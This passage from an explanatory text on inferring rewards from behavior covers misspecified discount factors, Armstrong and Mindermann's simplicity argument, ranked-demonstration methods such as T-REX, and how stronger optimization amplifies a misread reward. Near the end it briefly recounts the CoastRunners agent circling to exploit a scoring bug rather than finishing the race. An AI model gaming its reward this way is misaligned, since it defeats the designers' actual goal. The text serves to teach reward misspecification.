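Inferring a reward does not average out mistakes in this way. The operator discussed earlier has the costs of reward B (2.20 and 3.65) but ignores the future, and so replaces only 2.5% of new machines and 19% of worn ones. Suppose this is an oversight that the operator would regret.

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will use the same equations as before. The inferred running cost is correct, at 2.20, but V(new) − V(worn) comes to 2.01, so the inferred replacement cost is

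3.65 + 0.9 × 2.01 = 5.46

The analyst has mistaken the operator's neglect of the future for an extra dislike of replacements. The model reproduces both replacement rates exactly, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the log.

The error matters when someone plans with the inferred reward. Starting with a worn machine and never replacing it costs 2.20/(1 − 0.9) = 22.0 in total. Replacing every worn machine, which happens every second period, costs 5.46/(1 − 0.81) = 28.7 at the inferred price, so a planner will never replace a machine. At the true price, the total is only 19.2, so the operator should replace every worn machine. The planner therefore does worse than the operator, who replaced worn machines 19% of the time.

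### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Skalse and Abate point out that every simple behavioral model is somewhat wrong about people. For example, people often discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and they are sensitive to risk. They therefore ask which departures from the assumed model still allow an acceptable reward to be inferred. The answer depends on the model and on what counts as acceptable, such as having the same optimal decisions as the true reward.

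Assuming the wrong shock scale does not change which decisions are best under the inferred rewards. Apart from shaping, the error only multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the true scale is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the inferred rewards are half the true ones.

With some models, the analyst can also identify the best action when the assumed choice probabilities are wrong. In the version of the softmax rule that uses ordinary action values, the inferred values rank the actions in each state by how likely the expert is to choose them. If the expert takes the best action more often than any other, that action is therefore also best under the inferred reward. For example, an operator who makes the right choice 70% of the time, however much is at stake, violates the softmax rule. The analyst can still infer which choice is right, but will be wrong about how much worse each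 mistake is.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead the analyst to recover the wrong reward, as the example of the operator who ignores the future shows. Assuming the wrong transition law can do the same, because the analyst then subtracts the wrong future value from each action's total value.

When the expert is nearly indifferent, a small error in the choice probabilities can reverse the inferred preference. If an operator replaces 50.5% of worn machines, the analyst infers that replacing is slightly better than keeping, but at 49.5% the analyst infers the opposite. More generally, a reward and its negative lead to almost the same random behavior if the reward is small enough compared with the shocks, so a tiny departure from the assumed model can make the analyst infer the opposite of what the expert wants.

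Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who tried many models of human irrationality and found that a wrong one can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Making the model more accurate reduced the errors. Another study they cite, by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, found that misjudging which options the person had can be catastrophic. For instance, an analyst who doesn't know that the supplier had no machines in stock will think the operator preferred to keep the old one.

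### Can simplicity separate mistakes from preferences?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that one cannot infer the expert's reward and mistakes together by looking for the simplest combination that explains the behavior. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into a decision rule and includes all the person's biases.

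For any reward and any decision rule, some planner connects the two. Take the cost-minimizing operator, who keeps every new machine and replaces every worn one. All of these combinations produce exactly that rule:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| A worn machine costs $1,200 a period and a replacement costs $1,900 | Chooses the highest discounted total |
| The same amounts, but as gains | Chooses the lowest discounted total |
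| 1 for keeping a new machine or replacing a worn one, otherwise 0 | Chooses the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for keeping a new machine or replacing a worn one, otherwise 0 | Chooses the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Keeps new machines and replaces worn ones, whatever the reward |

Observing the operator under other conditions would not necessarily help, since one can extend the last three rows to cover any new behavior.

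To see whether simplicity would rule out the strange combinations, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any combination of a planner and a reward produces the decision rule when a program applies one to the other. No combination can therefore be much simpler than the rule itself.
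2. A short program can turn the decision rule into any of the last three combinations in the table. Their complexity is therefore close to the minimum.
3. The combination that people would consider reasonable contains extra information, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. It is therefore probably more complex.

The second row of the table shows a separate problem. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple. Without any assumption about the planner, the possible harm is also large. Whatever rule a program follows for the person, under some reward it loses at least half as much as the worst possible rule could lose under any reward.

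Some of the steps are better supported than others. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the reasonable combination could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. They call the third step a conjecture and support it mainly with the number and variety of known biases. But even if the reasonable combination were as simple as the others, simplicity would give no reason to choose it over them.

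In a 2019 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that, by similar reasoning, scientists could not separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which they seem able to do. The cases differ because two descriptions that make the same predictions are equally good for forecasting, but a program that acts for someone must identify which part of the description is the goal.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which they call *normative assumptions*. Their argument therefore still allows an analyst to infer rewards from behavior by adding assumptions that the behavior cannot supply.

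One way to make fewer assumptions is to learn the planner from tasks with known goals and then use it where the goals are unknown. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn behavioral models from data in 2019, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also depends on people making the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks.

### When the goal is known

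If the analyst knows the expert's goal, they can use it to find the expert's mistakes instead of inferring the goal from the expert's behavior. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), by Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong, did this by taking winning as the known reward. It studied whether professional servers aimed to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body.

A tennis server who uses several directions should have the same chance of winning the point with each. Otherwise, the server could win more points by using the better one more often. Suppose a server wins 68% of points when aiming left and 62% when aiming at the body, in otherwise identical situations, but uses both equally often. If the reward were unknown, an analyst could infer that the server likes body serves. Since the aim is to win, a better explanation is that the server wrongly believes the two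 serves are equally effective.

Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the players' serve strategies all gave the same chance of winning. They then calculated the best serving strategy against each receiver's observed play and found that most elite servers could have won significantly more service games by using it. The calculation holds the receiver's behavior fixed, so the gain might shrink once receivers adapted.

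The conclusion about the players' beliefs depends on the assumption that they are trying to win. It would be wrong if, say, players chose some serves to protect an injured shoulder. But it is much safer to assume that professional tennis players want to win than to assume any simple goal for someone choosing a career.

Records of outcomes can substitute for a known goal. Goldberg recommends modeling the clinician only when no reliable diagnoses are available, because a formula fitted to the diagnoses is more accurate. Comparing that formula with the model of the clinician also exposes the clinician's mistakes. In a study that Armstrong cites, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated with how suspicious a patient seemed (0.49), but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03).

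### Learning from ranked attempts

Sometimes nobody can write down the goal, but someone can tell which of two attempts was better. In 2019, Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced a method called T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to two attempts, it predicts that a person will prefer the second with probability

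e^R₂ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training adjusts the reward to minimize the log loss of these predictions. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behavior with the highest learned reward, which may be better than any demonstrated behavior.

Suppose three operators each start with a worn machine and work for 12 periods. One never replaces it. The others replace a machine after it has run worn for two periods or for one. The workshop's owner ranks their records from worst to best:

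| Behavior | Periods running a worn machine | Replacements | Owner's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replaces | 12 | 0 | Worst |
| Replaces after two worn periods | 6 | 3 | Middle |
| Replaces after one worn period | 4 | 4 | Best |
| Replaces at once (not demonstrated) | 0 | 6 | – |

Let c be the cost of a worn period and k the cost of a replacement. The owner prefers the third record to the second, so 4c + 4k is less than 6c + 3k, which means k is less than 2c. Then 6k, the cost of replacing worn machines at once, is less than 4c + 4k. Replacing them at once is therefore better than anything the operators did, even though the owner never saw it done.

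Copying the operators would not have produced this rule. In the three records, they kept a worn machine 22 times and replaced one 7 times, so choosing their most common action means never replacing a worn machine, which is the worst of the three behaviors. Averaging their choices fails here because they made the mistake more often than they took the right action.

In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, Brown and colleagues' method often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method depends on the learned reward staying accurate beyond the demonstrated range. The owner's ranking leads to the right answer because the costs add up as assumed. If frequent replacements wore out the workshop's crane, the three records might not show that wear.

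D-REX, a follow-up method by Brown, Goo and Scott Niekum, doesn't need human rankings. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the attempts on the assumption that noisier ones are worse. This is reasonable if the demonstrator is clearly better than chance. But the ranking can't reveal a systematic mistake if adding noise to the mistaken behavior usually makes the result worse.

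Letian Chen, Rohan Paleja and Matthew Gombolay argued in 2020 that such rankings leave out how quickly performance falls as noise increases. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline and used the curve to train the reward. In their simulated tasks, the learned reward correlated at about 0.95 with the true one, compared with about 0.75 for earlier methods.

### Why harder optimization can make things worse

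Going beyond the expert is an advantage only if the reward is right. The operator who ignores the future shows what happens otherwise. The table compares the misread replacement cost of 5.46 with the true cost of 3.65. In each case, an agent plans with a discount factor of 0.9 and follows the softmax rule, and a smaller scale means that it chooses the best action for its reward more reliably. The figures are the discounted running and replacement costs that the agent really incurs, starting with a worn machine:

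| Randomness in the agent's choices | Planning with the misread reward | Planning with the correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| Scale 0.5 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| None | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Reducing the randomness in the agent's choices lowers the cost when the reward is correct. It raises the cost when the reward is misread, because the random choices were partly making up for the error by leading the agent to replace some worn machines. The agent replaces 19% of them with randomness at scale 1, 7% at scale 0.5 and none without randomness.

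A strong optimizer can also find behavior that the designers never considered. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a program trained to maximize the score found a bug that let it score highly by crashing around in circles without finishing the course. People who play normally get more points as they race better, so their records would not have shown that the score was a poor measure of racing.

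A common precaution is to penalize the agent for departing from the expert's behavior, as the cloning term does in Lu and colleagues' driving policy. A strong penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the expert when the reward is right.
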